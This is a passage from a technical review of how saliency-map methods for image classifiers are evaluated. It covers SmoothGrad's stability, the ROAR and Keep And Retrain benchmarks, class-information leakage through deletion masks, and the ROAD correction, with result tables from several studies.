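| Networks compared | SSIM, raw | SSIM, averaged | Overlap, raw | Overlap, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ResNet-50s, different data | .163 | .227 | .061 | .122 |
| ResNet-50 and Swin-T | .095 | .140 | .025 | .068 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | .201 | .201 | .047 | .100 |

Swin-T is a transformer, and ConvNeXt-T is a newer convolutional network. Averaging at least doubled the overlap in every row, but the highest overlap was only 12%, so two networks with the same architecture and task still give mostly different top pixels.

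Agarwal and colleagues prove a similar result for changes to the image. When the image changes slightly, the change in the SmoothGrad map is at most proportional to the size of the image change times the network's largest gradient, divided by $\sigma$. This bound addresses the problem that motivated SmoothGrad, which is that gradients can vary wildly between two images that look the same.

The value of stability depends on the user's purpose. Ye and Farnia suggest that a scientist who uses a network to learn about a disease wants patterns that persist after retraining, while an engineer tracing a misclassification wants to know about this particular network. For the engineer, extra agreement between the networks' saliency maps could be a fault, because two networks trained on different data may rely on different pixels.

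### Changing the noise level in practice

In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) measured how much SmoothGrad maps depend on the method's settings. They used 1,735 ImageNet photographs and tested standard versions of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 alongside "robust" versions trained to withstand adversarial changes to the image. They compared reference maps made at a noise level of 0.2 with maps made at 0.1 and 0.3. The standard networks' maps changed considerably more than the robust networks' maps. On average, the rank correlation with the reference maps was 2.5 times as high for the robust GoogLeNet as for the standard one.

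The frequency account explains the difference. A robust network has little fine structure for noise to remove, so its smoothed versions are similar across noise levels. The standard networks have a lot of it, and each noise level removes a different share. Bansal and colleagues found that even the raw gradients of robust networks show recognisable outlines of the object.

The number of samples also mattered. In one example, the pixel-by-pixel difference between the maps from 50 and from 800 samples was more than five times as large for the standard ResNet as for the robust one, although the maps looked alike. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change beyond 50 samples, but that may be true only of a map's appearance, not its exact pixel ranking.

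Bansal and colleagues also compared SmoothGrad maps of the standard ResNet with raw gradient maps of the robust ResNet. Increasing the number of samples from zero to 800 raised the similarity by a factor of up to about 1.4. The researchers warn that averaging can mislead users by making two completely different classifiers look more alike.

A more charitable reading is that the two networks respond similarly to larger input changes, and that averaging removes the fine sensitivity in which they differ. The averaged map would then describe their coarse behaviour accurately. But that fine sensitivity makes the standard network easy to fool, so a user who judges the network by its SmoothGrad map may think it is more robust than it is.

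## Retraining experiments: the ROAR benchmark

If a saliency map ranks pixels well, removing its top-ranked pixels should make the classifier fail, but the classifier may also fail simply because it was not trained on pictures with missing pixels. Hooker and colleagues' ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) benchmark addresses this by training a new classifier on the altered pictures. Among noise-averaging methods, plain SmoothGrad did worse than a random ranking of the pixels, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than every other method in the comparison.

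### Why deletion alone misleads

Hooker and colleagues first ranked the pixels in each ImageNet photograph at random and replaced the top 90% with the mean colour. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% on the intact photographs to 0.5% on the altered ones. Judged by that drop, the random ranking would look like an excellent saliency map, even though it contains no information.

A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53% accuracy. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was therefore still present in the remaining tenth of the pixels. Of the 76 points that the first network lost, only about 13 reflect missing information that a new network could not make up for. The rest came from showing the first network a kind of picture it had never seen.

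The same thing happened with real saliency maps. Without retraining, deleting the pixels ranked highest by the raw gradient, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation lowered accuracy steeply, so all three methods seemed to work. After retraining, most of the accuracy came back, and deleting those pixels lowered accuracy less than deleting random ones.

### The procedure

For each method, ROAR works as follows:

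1. Train a classifier on the intact images and use it to compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In every image, replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels with the mean colour. Make further copies of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. For each copy, train a new classifier from random starting weights and measure its accuracy on the equally damaged test images.
4. Repeat the training five times and average the accuracies.

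Lower accuracy counts as better, because it means that the new classifier could not do without the deleted pixels.

Hooker and colleagues used ResNet-50 for every experiment, training it on ImageNet (1.28 million training images), Food-101 (75,750 photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (47,386 photographs of birds). They evaluated 18 estimators, including the three base methods, their squares, and SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad applied to each base method. Every averaged map used 15 noisy copies of the image. The test and a reversed version of it required 540 damaged datasets, and they trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700.

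Two controls do not use the model. One ranks the pixels at random, and the other ranks them with a Sobel filter, a fixed edge detector. A saliency map that uses the trained network's weights should beat both.

### A check with sixteen features

To validate the procedure, Hooker and colleagues made artificial data with a known answer. Each example consists of 16 numbers,

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

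where $z$, $\eta$ and $\epsilon$ are random draws and the label is whether $z$ is positive. The vectors $a$ and $d$ are fixed, and only the first four entries of $a$ differ from zero, so only four features contain any trace of the label. The disturbance $\eta$ runs through all 16 and is roughly ten times as strong as the signal.

They fitted a linear model by least squares and deleted features in the correct order, in random order and in reverse order. The reverse order is the worst possible ranking because it puts the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even under this ranking. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until all 12 uninformative features (75% of the total) were gone, then dropped sharply.

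Hooker and colleagues' conclusion that retraining exposes the bad ranking holds if a good ranking puts the features with information about the label first. But a faithful ranking puts the features the fitted model uses first, and these can be different features. For example, a least-squares model can use the 12 "uninformative" features to estimate the disturbance $\eta$ and subtract it from the others.

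Three features are enough to show the problem:

$$x_1 = \frac{z}{10} + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \frac{2z}{10} + \eta, \qquad x_3 = \eta$$

A model that computes $5x_2 - 5x_3$ recovers $z$ exactly and is always right. Feature $x_3$ contains no information about the label, but if we replace it with its mean of zero, the output becomes $z + 5\eta$, which has the correct sign only about 56% of the time. A retrained model can compute $10x_2 - 10x_1$ instead, which also equals $z$, and accuracy returns to 100%. ROAR would therefore rate $x_3$ as unimportant, although the original model depended on it. Some of the accuracy loss that retraining reverses is real evidence about the original model.

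### Accuracy after removal

For maps based on the raw gradient, these are the accuracies in per cent after deleting the top-ranked 90% of pixels and retraining:

| Ranking | Food-101 | Birdsnap | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 84.54 | 66.65 | 76.68 |
| Random | 68.37 | 38.12 | 63.53 |
| Sobel filter | 69.58 | 44.33 | 65.94 |
| Raw gradient | 78.36 | 56.08 | 66.75 |
| SmoothGrad | 83.14 | 65.02 | above random |
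| SmoothGrad-Squared | 8.34 | 12.40 | 11.09 |
| VarGrad | 15.69 | 9.23 | 10.41 |

Plain SmoothGrad did worse than chance on all three datasets, and clearly worse than a single raw gradient map on Food-101 and Birdsnap, despite requiring 15 times as much computation. Deleting 90% of each Food-101 picture in SmoothGrad's order lowered the new network's accuracy by only 1.4 points, compared with 76 points for SmoothGrad-Squared's order.

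The squared and variance versions also pulled ahead well before the 90% mark. On ImageNet, accuracy fell as follows:

| Pixels deleted | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.65 | 71.02 | 69.13 | 67.06 | 63.53 |
| Raw gradient | 72.94 | 72.22 | 70.97 | 70.72 | 66.75 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 69.35 | 60.28 | 41.55 | 29.45 | 11.09 |
| VarGrad | 69.24 | 57.48 | 39.23 | 30.13 | 10.41 |

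On Birdsnap, deleting just the 10% of pixels ranked highest by SmoothGrad-Squared reduced accuracy to 42.88%, compared with 60.11% for random deletion. On Food-101, the two methods differed little at 10% deletion (79.29% and 80.66%, respectively).

Both versions improved all three base methods. They worked best with the raw gradient on Food-101 and ImageNet, and with Guided Backpropagation on Birdsnap, where accuracy dropped to about 5%. SmoothGrad, which averages maps with their signs included, did poorly except with Guided Backpropagation. It improved those maps on all three datasets and beat random deletion at 10% and 30%, but did worse than random deletion at 90%.

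VarGrad, which scores fluctuation alone, did about as well as SmoothGrad-Squared. This counts against the view that the fluctuation is meaningless noise.

Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two successful methods tend to delete whole objects, while the others delete pixels scattered across the picture. This difference does not follow from the formulas, and they left the explanation to future work. A NeurIPS reviewer of their paper also noted that the two methods succeed by removing objects completely, and called the goal of an importance estimator unclear. Deleting the whole dish from a photograph of food will hurt any new classifier, whichever part of the dish the original classifier relied on. A hand-drawn outline, made without access to the classifier, would presumably do well for the same reason.

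### Squaring without averaging

Squaring alone might explain SmoothGrad-Squared's whole gain. Hooker and colleagues tested this by squaring single maps from the three base methods, without noise or averaging. Squaring a single map gives the same ranking as taking absolute values. All three methods improved to slightly better than random, and Guided Backpropagation gained 8.43 points at 90% deletion.

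These gains are small compared with a drop from 63.53% to 11.09%. Neither squaring alone nor averaging signed maps produces the large effect, which requires squaring the maps first and then averaging them.

Averaging the signed maps and then ranking pixels by magnitude would help explain why SmoothGrad-Squared outperforms SmoothGrad, but the published results don't include this combination. This ranking would place strongly negative pixels near the top, but not those whose positive and negative gradients cancel. If it did as well as SmoothGrad-Squared, the plain mean would contain the relevant information and the signed ranking would have hidden it. If it did badly, the relevant information would be in the variation that averaging cancels. VarGrad's result shows that this variation is sufficient, but not that the mean is useless.

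### What ranking by signed value does

Hooker and colleagues ranked the pixels in the unsquared maps by signed value, from most positive to most negative. If half the values in a map are negative, deleting the top 50% removes every pixel with a positive value. Deleting 90% leaves only the most negative tenth, the pixels where brightening would lower the class score fastest.

In a photograph, pixels with negative values can matter as much as those with positive ones, so a signed ranking leaves many of the most influential pixels until last. Random deletion removes nine tenths of them. A map could therefore be very good at finding influential pixels and still do worse than chance in this test, because it ranks half of them last.

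Hooker and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the squaring control, suggesting that magnitude may be a far better guide to importance than sign. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, found that whether to keep the sign depends on the task. Their saliency method, FullGrad, combines the gradients at the pixels with those at units inside the network. In removal tests on photographs, it did better with absolute values. They also tried to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3 by deleting the pixels that count for 8 and against 3. The signed version did better there, since deleting the right strokes requires knowing which class each one supports.

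### Keep And Retrain

Hooker and colleagues also ran ROAR in reverse. Keep And Retrain (KAR) keeps the top-ranked pixels and replaces all the others with the mean colour before training the new network. Higher accuracy is now better, since a good map should put the pixels that suffice for classification at the top. With 10% of the pixels kept, the accuracies were:

| Ranking | Food-101 | Birdsnap | ImageNet |
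|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.13 | 37.24 | 63.60 |
| Sobel filter | 69.08 | 44.81 | 65.79 |
| Raw gradient | 78.82 | 57.51 | 67.63 |
| SmoothGrad | 83.30 | 64.64 | above random |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 73.05 | 55.32 | 63.25 |
| VarGrad | 74.24 | 55.03 | 53.38 |

The ranking is now reversed. SmoothGrad, which came last in the removal test, does best on Food-101 and Birdsnap. Keeping only the tenth of pixels it ranks highest gives almost the same accuracy as the full image. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad do worse than even a single raw gradient map, and on ImageNet neither beats a random choice of pixels.

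VarGrad's 53.38% on ImageNet may come from a failed training run or a misprint. SmoothGrad-Squared scores 63.25% at the same setting, and the two are less than 0.1 points apart when 30% of pixels are kept. The general finding does not depend on VarGrad's figure, because SmoothGrad-Squared's 63.25% is no better than random either. With Guided Backpropagation as the base method, both versions are level with random or below it on Food-101 and ImageNet.

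KAR also lets us check how signed ranking affects the results. Removing the top 90% and keeping the top 10% both leave a tenth of the pixels, from opposite ends of the ranking. For random rankings the two ends should be equivalent, and on Food-101 they gave accuracies of 68.37% and 68.13%. The two ends gave 83.14% and 83.30% for SmoothGrad, and 78.36% and 78.82% for the raw gradient. On Birdsnap the ends are similarly close. So the pixels that SmoothGrad ranks last are about as useful to a new network as those it ranks first, and both are far more useful than a random tenth. We would expect this if strongly positive and strongly negative pixels matter equally.

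SmoothGrad's highest- and lowest-ranked pixels are also both more useful than the raw gradient's. Averaging may therefore have improved the map, and ROAR may have scored the improvement as a failure because it put useful pixels at the bottom of the ranking as well as the top. Alternatively, the pattern of deleted pixels may itself reveal the class and raise accuracy at both ends of the ranking. Still, the first possibility makes "worse than chance" a poor summary of how much information a SmoothGrad map contains.

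*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) introduces DiffROAR, a test that compares networks retrained on the top-ranked pixels with networks retrained on the bottom-ranked ones. Its results for raw gradients barely changed with the learning rate and other training settings, which addresses the worry that retraining results depend on those settings. In the Food-101 results of Hooker and colleagues, subtracting the figure for the bottom tenth from the figure for the top tenth gives 0.2 points for SmoothGrad, 0.5 for the raw gradient and 65 for SmoothGrad-Squared. SmoothGrad-Squared therefore separates useful pixels from useless ones, while signed SmoothGrad places useful pixels at both ends of its ranking.

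### Is keeping only an easier test?

Hooker and colleagues give the reversal little weight. They say KAR distinguishes poorly between methods, since all of them score within a similar range, and argue that it is easier to find pixels to preserve than pixels whose removal does the most damage.

The scores are closer together than in the removal test, especially when the test keeps half the picture or more. When it keeps only 10%, they still range from 67% to 83% on Food-101 and from 37% to 65% on Birdsnap. Keeping a random tenth of the picture is the same as deleting a random 90%, so the difference between the paired scores for random rankings roughly measures the noise between experiments. That difference is less than one point on every dataset. SmoothGrad's ten-point lead over SmoothGrad-Squared on Food-101 is therefore a real difference that needs an explanation.

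One explanation is the arrangement of the pixels. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are similar, so a scattered tenth of them gives a coarse copy of the whole picture, which is why a random tenth supports 63% accuracy on ImageNet. A compact tenth shows only one patch of the picture. When the test removes pixels instead, compact selections have the advantage, because they leave no pixels inside the hole that a network could use to fill it in. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh et al., 2019) noted that grainy maps leave parts of a feature visible after deletion, while smooth maps cover it completely. The two tests therefore reward opposite shapes to some extent, and neither result can be credited entirely to how well a map identifies important pixels.

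Mundhenk, Chen and Friedland (2019), in *Efficient Saliency Maps for Explainable AI*, argue that a fair evaluation needs both tests. Removing the top 30% deletes those pixels as one group, so the result doesn't depend on their order within it. Keeping only the top 10% does test whether the best pixels come first. They added up the ImageNet accuracies of Hooker and colleagues over all five levels, written as fractions, and subtracted the removal total from the keeping total:

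| Ranking | Keeping (higher is better) | Removal (lower is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 3.57 | 3.54 | 0.04 |
| Raw gradient with SmoothGrad-Squared | 3.52 | 2.12 | 1.41 |

SmoothGrad-Squared clearly wins on the combined score, but the entire gain comes from the removal test, and its score on the keeping test fell slightly. Adding the two scores gives removal most of the weight because removal scores vary much more. Grad-CAM++, which produces coarse blobs without noise averaging, scored 1.37 in the same comparison.

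### Redundant pixels and a different model

ROAR measures how well a new classifier learns from images with certain pixels removed, rather than testing the original classifier on those images. According to Hooker and colleagues, if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If it doesn't, they conclude that either those pixels weren't useful to the original model or the remaining pixels contain the same information.

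The second possibility can give a faithful map a poor score. Suppose a map correctly highlights the leaf that a butterfly classifier relies on. When ROAR deletes the leaf, the new classifier learns to recognise the wings, so accuracy hardly changes and the map scores poorly. Srinivas and Fleuret make the general objection that retraining can lead a model to rely on parts of the picture it previously ignored.

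Hooker and colleagues respond by measuring accuracy at several levels of deletion. Accuracy should fall abruptly once the last of a set of redundant features is gone, as it did in the sixteen-feature check. They concede that this isn't enough for every type of model. A decision stump bases its prediction on a single feature. If two features are copies of each other, the stump uses one, and when that one is deleted, the retrained stump uses the other with no loss of accuracy. A random ranking can then appear better than the correct one.

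For such models they recommend recomputing the saliency maps after every round of retraining, which required too much computation at their scale. They consider this unnecessary for deep networks, where all inputs can contribute to the prediction. But a network that can use every input may still rely heavily on one of two equivalent cues, and photographs contain many such cues.

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reviews the drawbacks of ROAR and asks whether retraining is always necessary. In an experiment on enlarged CIFAR-10 images, a ResNet-50 soon changed its predictions as random patches were removed, while a vision transformer kept most of its predictions even with large parts of the image missing. A model that tolerates missing patches this well may not need retraining, because a removal test can examine the original network directly. The ROAR results for noise averaging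 come from ResNet-50, which tolerates missing patches poorly.

### ROAR results from other groups

Retraining takes so much compute that most later ROAR experiments have used small images. The base methods did poorly in these experiments too. Khakzar and colleagues, who retrained three times per setting on CIFAR-10 and Birdsnap, found the raw gradient and Integrated Gradients ineffective. In the CIFAR-10 run of *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy under Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed.

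Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) tested plain SmoothGrad on CIFAR-10 in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*. They summarised accuracy over all deletion levels as an area, where lower is better, and obtained 0.5536 for SmoothGrad, 0.5568 for the raw gradient and 0.5562 for random deletion. In their version of Keep And Retrain, where lower is also better, the figures were 0.4444, 0.4455 and 0.4438. SmoothGrad therefore did about as well as chance in both tests. These results may differ from those of Hooker and colleagues because Kim and colleagues first set map values below a threshold to zero, which leaves many pixels tied and pushes any ranking towards a random one.

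Srinivas and Fleuret independently tested SmoothGrad-Squared on CIFAR-100, using a nine-layer network and three runs per setting. They included it because of its strong results in the original benchmark. Their own method, FullGrad, lowered accuracy more than SmoothGrad-Squared, the raw gradient, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM did, so noise averaging is not the only way to score well on ROAR.

In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) later tested the combination missing from the original study, squaring SmoothGrad maps after averaging, alongside SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad on three datasets. They warn against ranking methods by ROAR alone, partly because it favours blurry masks. Researchers still use ROAR as evidence for new methods. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that its method reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy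 to about 30% with half the pixels deleted, and concludes that the method most accurately identifies the features essential to the model's decision. The drop shows that removing those pixels makes a retrained network less accurate, but it is weaker evidence that the network that produced the map relied on them.

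## Class information leaking through the mask, and the ROAD correction

In ROAR, plain SmoothGrad did worse than a random ranking, possibly because the pattern of deleted pixels revealed the class and the retrained network hardly needed the remaining ones. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution*, call this class-information leakage and propose a corrected removal test, ROAD (RemOve And Debias). In their experiments on small photographs, Integrated Gradients with plain SmoothGrad went from last to first among the Integrated Gradients variants after the correction.

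### The left-or-right example

Suppose a classifier has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A faithful map highlights the object. ROAR replaces those pixels with the mean colour, which leaves a grey patch on one side. A network trained on these pictures never sees the object, but it learns that a grey patch on the left means "left". Its accuracy stays high. Under ROAR, high accuracy implies that the deleted pixels were unimportant, so the faithful map scores poorly.

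The same clue raises a map's score in Keep And Retrain, the reversed test, where high accuracy is good. Rong and colleagues describe a map that deletes pixels from the top of the picture for one class and from the bottom for the other, whatever the picture shows. A new network can tell the class from the position of the hole, so this meaningless map gets the best possible score.

Leakage therefore makes a map look worse in ROAR and better in the other test. Plain SmoothGrad showed this pattern in the benchmark of Hooker and colleagues. Masks from a random ranking contain no information about the class, so a map that leaks can score worse than random in ROAR even when the pixels it picks out are more important.

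### Three terms in the outcome

Rong and colleagues separate the clue in the mask from the information in the pixels. Write $C$ for the class, $M$ for the mask and $x'$ for the picture after filling. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ measures, in bits, how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. A vertical bar means "for someone who already knows". Then

$$\underbrace{I(x';C)}_{\text{outcome}} = \underbrace{I(C;x' \mid M)}_{\text{feature information}} + \underbrace{I(C;M)}_{\text{mask information}} - \underbrace{I(C;M \mid x')}_{\text{mitigator}}$$

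- The outcome is everything the filled picture reveals about the class. It limits how accurate a retrained network can be. With two equally common classes, for example, half a bit puts the best achievable accuracy between 75% and 89%.
- Feature information is what the filled picture adds for someone who already knows which pixels are missing. This is the quantity a removal test should measure.
- Mask information is what the pattern of deleted pixels reveals without any pixel values.
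- The mitigator is what the mask would still add for someone who has seen the filled picture. It is large when the filling hides the mask well, because the network then can't use the clue.

In the left-or-right task the class is worth one bit, and we can work out the terms for three cases:

| Deleted pixels and fill | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigator | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
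| The object, filled with a fixed colour | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The object, filled seamlessly with background | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The same strip of sky in every picture | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When removed pixels are filled with a fixed colour, deleting the object and deleting an irrelevant strip of sky give the same outcome, so ROAR can't distinguish a perfect map from a useless one. If the fill blends into the surrounding image, the two outcomes differ again.

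The mitigator vanishes when the deleted pixels are filled with a fixed colour, because the colour shows which pixels were deleted. The mask can then be reconstructed from the filled picture, so a separate copy of it adds no information. The outcome is then the feature information plus all the mask information.

The information a mask carries about the class is never negative, so with a fixed fill, leakage can only raise the accuracy a new network can reach. It can therefore make a good map look bad in ROAR, but not the reverse. Leakage could explain plain SmoothGrad's poor result there, but not the success of the squared and variance versions. Their masks lowered accuracy far more than random masks, which contain no clue to the class.

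### Training a network on masks alone

To measure the leak on real images, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset. The network reached 84.5% accuracy on the intact test images. They then made saliency maps with Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, using each alone and with SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad, for eight methods in all.

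Next they trained another ResNet-18 on the masks alone. Its input showed which pixels ROAR would delete, but no colours or brightness values. Random guessing would give 10% accuracy. With masks from Integrated Gradients plus SmoothGrad, the network reached almost 80%, about five points below the network that saw the full images.

This shows that the masks contain class information, but a retrained network can use it only if it can find the mask in the filled picture. Rong and colleagues tested whether the mask can be found by training a three-layer convolutional network to label each pixel as original or filled. The network made almost no errors when the fill was the mean colour. The mitigator must therefore be close to zero, and nearly all the mask information is available to the networks that ROAR trains.

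### How the class gets into the mask

Some leakage depends on which class the map explains. *Don't be fooled* (2023) distinguishes maps that use the label as an input from maps computed from the image alone. It proves that a map made with the label can select a subset of features that predicts the label better than the complete input does. Suppose the labels are coin flips unrelated to the pictures. If a method deletes the top of each picture for heads and the bottom for tails, the mask predicts the label perfectly, even though the full picture predicts it no better than chance.

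A map computed without the label can't add information about the label, because the map is determined by the picture. This is a reason to compute SmoothGrad maps for the class the model predicts, which also comes from the picture, rather than for the true label. But doing so doesn't fix the left-or-right problem, where the mask adds no information about the label and only moves existing information from the deleted object to the shape of the hole.

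The problem also appears outside ROAR. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) studied networks trained to select the inputs that matter to a classifier, and found that they can encode the classifier's prediction in their choice of inputs. It proposed an evaluation called EVAL-X. According to *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2024), EVAL-X measures accuracy with a network trained on images in which each pixel has a 50% chance of being masked. Because those masks are random, the network cannot learn to link a mask's shape to a class.

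*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) instead adds a trigger to a picture that makes the classifier predict a chosen class, then replaces the pixels a map highlights with the same pixels from the clean picture. Because the replacement pixels are real image content, the paper argues that any leak is negligible. This method requires a clean version of the picture, whereas ROAD is meant for ordinary photographs.

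### Noisy linear imputation

An ideal fill would make the mask impossible to detect. Rong and colleagues note that the mask and picture generally cannot be completely independent, because both can depend on the class. They therefore aim for a fill that reveals as little as possible about the mask. Their method, noisy linear imputation, relies on the similarity of neighbouring pixels. In CIFAR-10, the correlation is 0.89 between pixels that share a side and 0.82 between diagonal neighbours.

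1. For each deleted pixel, write an equation that sets its value to a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four that share a side get a weight of 1/6 each, and the four diagonal ones get 1/12 each. The weights add up to 1.
2. Insert the known values of the neighbours that remain. Neighbours that are also missing stay in the equation as unknowns.
3. Solve all the equations together. The system is sparse, meaning that each equation involves only a few of the unknowns, so a computer can solve it quickly even for large holes.
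4. Add a small amount of random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, to the filled values.

If two adjacent pixels $a$ and $b$ are missing, for instance, their known neighbours might contribute 0.4 to the first equation and 0.5 to the second. Solving $a = 0.4 + b/6$ and $b = 0.5 + a/6$ then gives about 0.50 for $a$ and 0.58 for $b$. Without the noise in step 4, each filled pixel would exactly equal the weighted average of its neighbours, and a network could learn to detect this.

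The detector network was much worse at spotting pixels filled this way than pixels filled with the mean colour, though still better than it would have been with an ideal fill.

The change also shows up in the accuracy of retrained networks. These are the percentages after deleting the pixels ranked highest by Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad:

| Pixels deleted | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
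| Mean colour | 74.94 | 75.62 | 74.95 | 73.73 | 65.18 |
| Filled from neighbours | 69.72 | 67.28 | 67.52 | 66.46 | 60.37 |

When deleted pixels are filled with the mean colour, deleting half the picture costs no more accuracy than deleting a tenth. This is easier to explain if the new network uses the mask than if it relies on the remaining pixels. Filling from neighbouring pixels makes the pictures look more natural, which should help the network, but its accuracy is 5 to 8 points lower, most likely because it can no longer get as much class information from the mask.

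### Agreement between tests

Accuracy should fall quickly when a good map's top-ranked pixels are deleted first, and slowly when its bottom-ranked pixels are deleted first. The two removal orders should therefore lead to the same conclusion about a map. Rong and colleagues ranked their eight methods under both removal orders and measured the agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. They also compared rankings from retrained networks with rankings from the original network.

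As a third kind of fill, they tried a generative adversarial network (GAN), trained to invent plausible content for the missing pixels.

| Rankings compared | Mean colour | From neighbours | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, both orders, retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10, both orders, not retrained | 0.01 | 0.58 | −0.07 |
| CIFAR-10, retrained or not, top pixels first | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
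| CIFAR-10, retrained or not, bottom pixels first | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Food-101, both orders, retrained | −0.26 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Food-101, both orders, not retrained | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.44 |
| Food-101, retrained or not, top pixels first | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Food-101, retrained or not, bottom pixels first | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.54 |

On CIFAR-10, filling removed pixels from their neighbours raised the agreement between removal orders from none to 0.61. The rankings with and without retraining also became very similar, so Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining. In the resulting test, ROAD, the original network classifies pictures filled by noisy linear imputation. Scoring one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR on the same graphics card.

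ROAD doesn't retrain the network, so it tests the same one that produced the map. This also answers the objection that a retrained network may rely on different features. Results for a ResNet-50 on Food-101 support dropping retraining, since agreement between the results with and without it was 0.81 for both removal orders.

The Food-101 results don't support the claim that ROAD's two removal orders agree. Filling from neighbours helped when the networks were retrained, but without retraining, as in ROAD, agreement fell from 0.32 to −0.03. Rong and colleagues note that the accuracy curves on Food-101 lie close together, so small differences can change the order. They also doubt that perfect agreement is desirable, because one method might be particularly good at identifying irrelevant pixels. Both points are reasonable, but they mean that a ROAD ranking on large photographs may depend on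 whether the test removes the most or least important pixels first.

The GAN results also complicate the leakage explanation. If leakage caused most of the disagreement between removal orders, the fill that best hides the mask should bring the most agreement. The GAN hid the mask best, as measured by the detector network, but its agreement on CIFAR-10 was only 0.32 with retraining and −0.07 without. This is possibly because the GAN sometimes invents features, such as new patterns on one dog's body, which could disturb the rankings. Still, the improvement to 0.61 may come partly from other properties of the linear fill, and Rong and colleagues say only that leakage "might" be responsible for a major share of the inconsistency.

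### The reversal for Integrated Gradients

For Integrated Gradients and its three averaged versions, Rong and colleagues found these rankings on CIFAR-10 with retraining, judging mainly by the first half of the pixels removed:

| Fill and removal order | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour, top pixels first (ROAR) | Unaveraged | VarGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared | SmoothGrad |
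| Mean colour, bottom pixels first | SmoothGrad | Unaveraged | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
| From neighbours, top pixels first | SmoothGrad | Unaveraged | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
| From neighbours, bottom pixels first | SmoothGrad | Unaveraged | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |

When the test deletes the top pixels first, the new fill moves plain SmoothGrad from worst to best. The squared and variance versions rank below the unaveraged map. ROAD, which skips the retraining, also ranks plain SmoothGrad above unaveraged Integrated Gradients.

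The squared and variance versions ranked below the unaveraged map under the mean colour even before the correction, which lowered VarGrad from second place to last and left SmoothGrad-Squared third. Hooker and colleagues had found that both versions improved Integrated Gradients on all three of their datasets, which consist of much larger photographs. On CIFAR-10, squaring already lacked that advantage under the mean colour, so Rong and colleagues' results don't show that its large advantage on ImageNet disappears once the leak is closed.

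The bottom-first ranking is the same with either fill. Hooker and colleagues trusted ROAR over Keep And Retrain, the bottom-first test, but in this family the correction changed only ROAR's ranking.

In ROAD's results for plain SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients as the base method, deleting the top-ranked 10% of pixels lowers the original network's accuracy from 84.5% to 67.66%, while deleting the bottom-ranked 10% lowers it only to 82.20%. Deleting the top-ranked half lowers accuracy to 45.63%, compared with 80.97% for the bottom-ranked half. Because the network is not retrained after the deletions, these results are direct evidence that an averaged map can identify pixels the original model uses.

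### Guided Backpropagation

The same averaging fails when the base method is Guided Backpropagation. These are ROAD's accuracies for plain SmoothGrad with both base methods:

| Pixels deleted | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, top first | 67.66 | 54.05 | 45.63 | 36.87 | 24.55 |
| Integrated Gradients, bottom first | 82.20 | 81.76 | 80.97 | 77.89 | 56.74 |
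| Guided Backpropagation, top first | 74.57 | 68.70 | 64.82 | 57.68 | 32.59 |
| Guided Backpropagation, bottom first | 71.84 | 63.79 | 59.69 | 55.09 | 35.72 |

At deletion levels up to 70%, removing the pixels that averaged Guided Backpropagation ranks lowest hurts the network more than removing those it ranks highest. With retraining and the same fill, deleting 10% of the pixels from either end of the ranking gives nearly the same result, 72.83% and 72.86%.

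The sign of the scores may explain the difference. A high positive score from Integrated Gradients means the pixel raised the class score, whether it is bright or dark. In Guided Backpropagation, the sign depends on whether brightening the pixel would raise the class score, so a signed ranking like the one Hooker and colleagues used puts some influential pixels last. Rong and colleagues say they made their maps with Hooker and colleagues' settings, but they didn't test this explanation.

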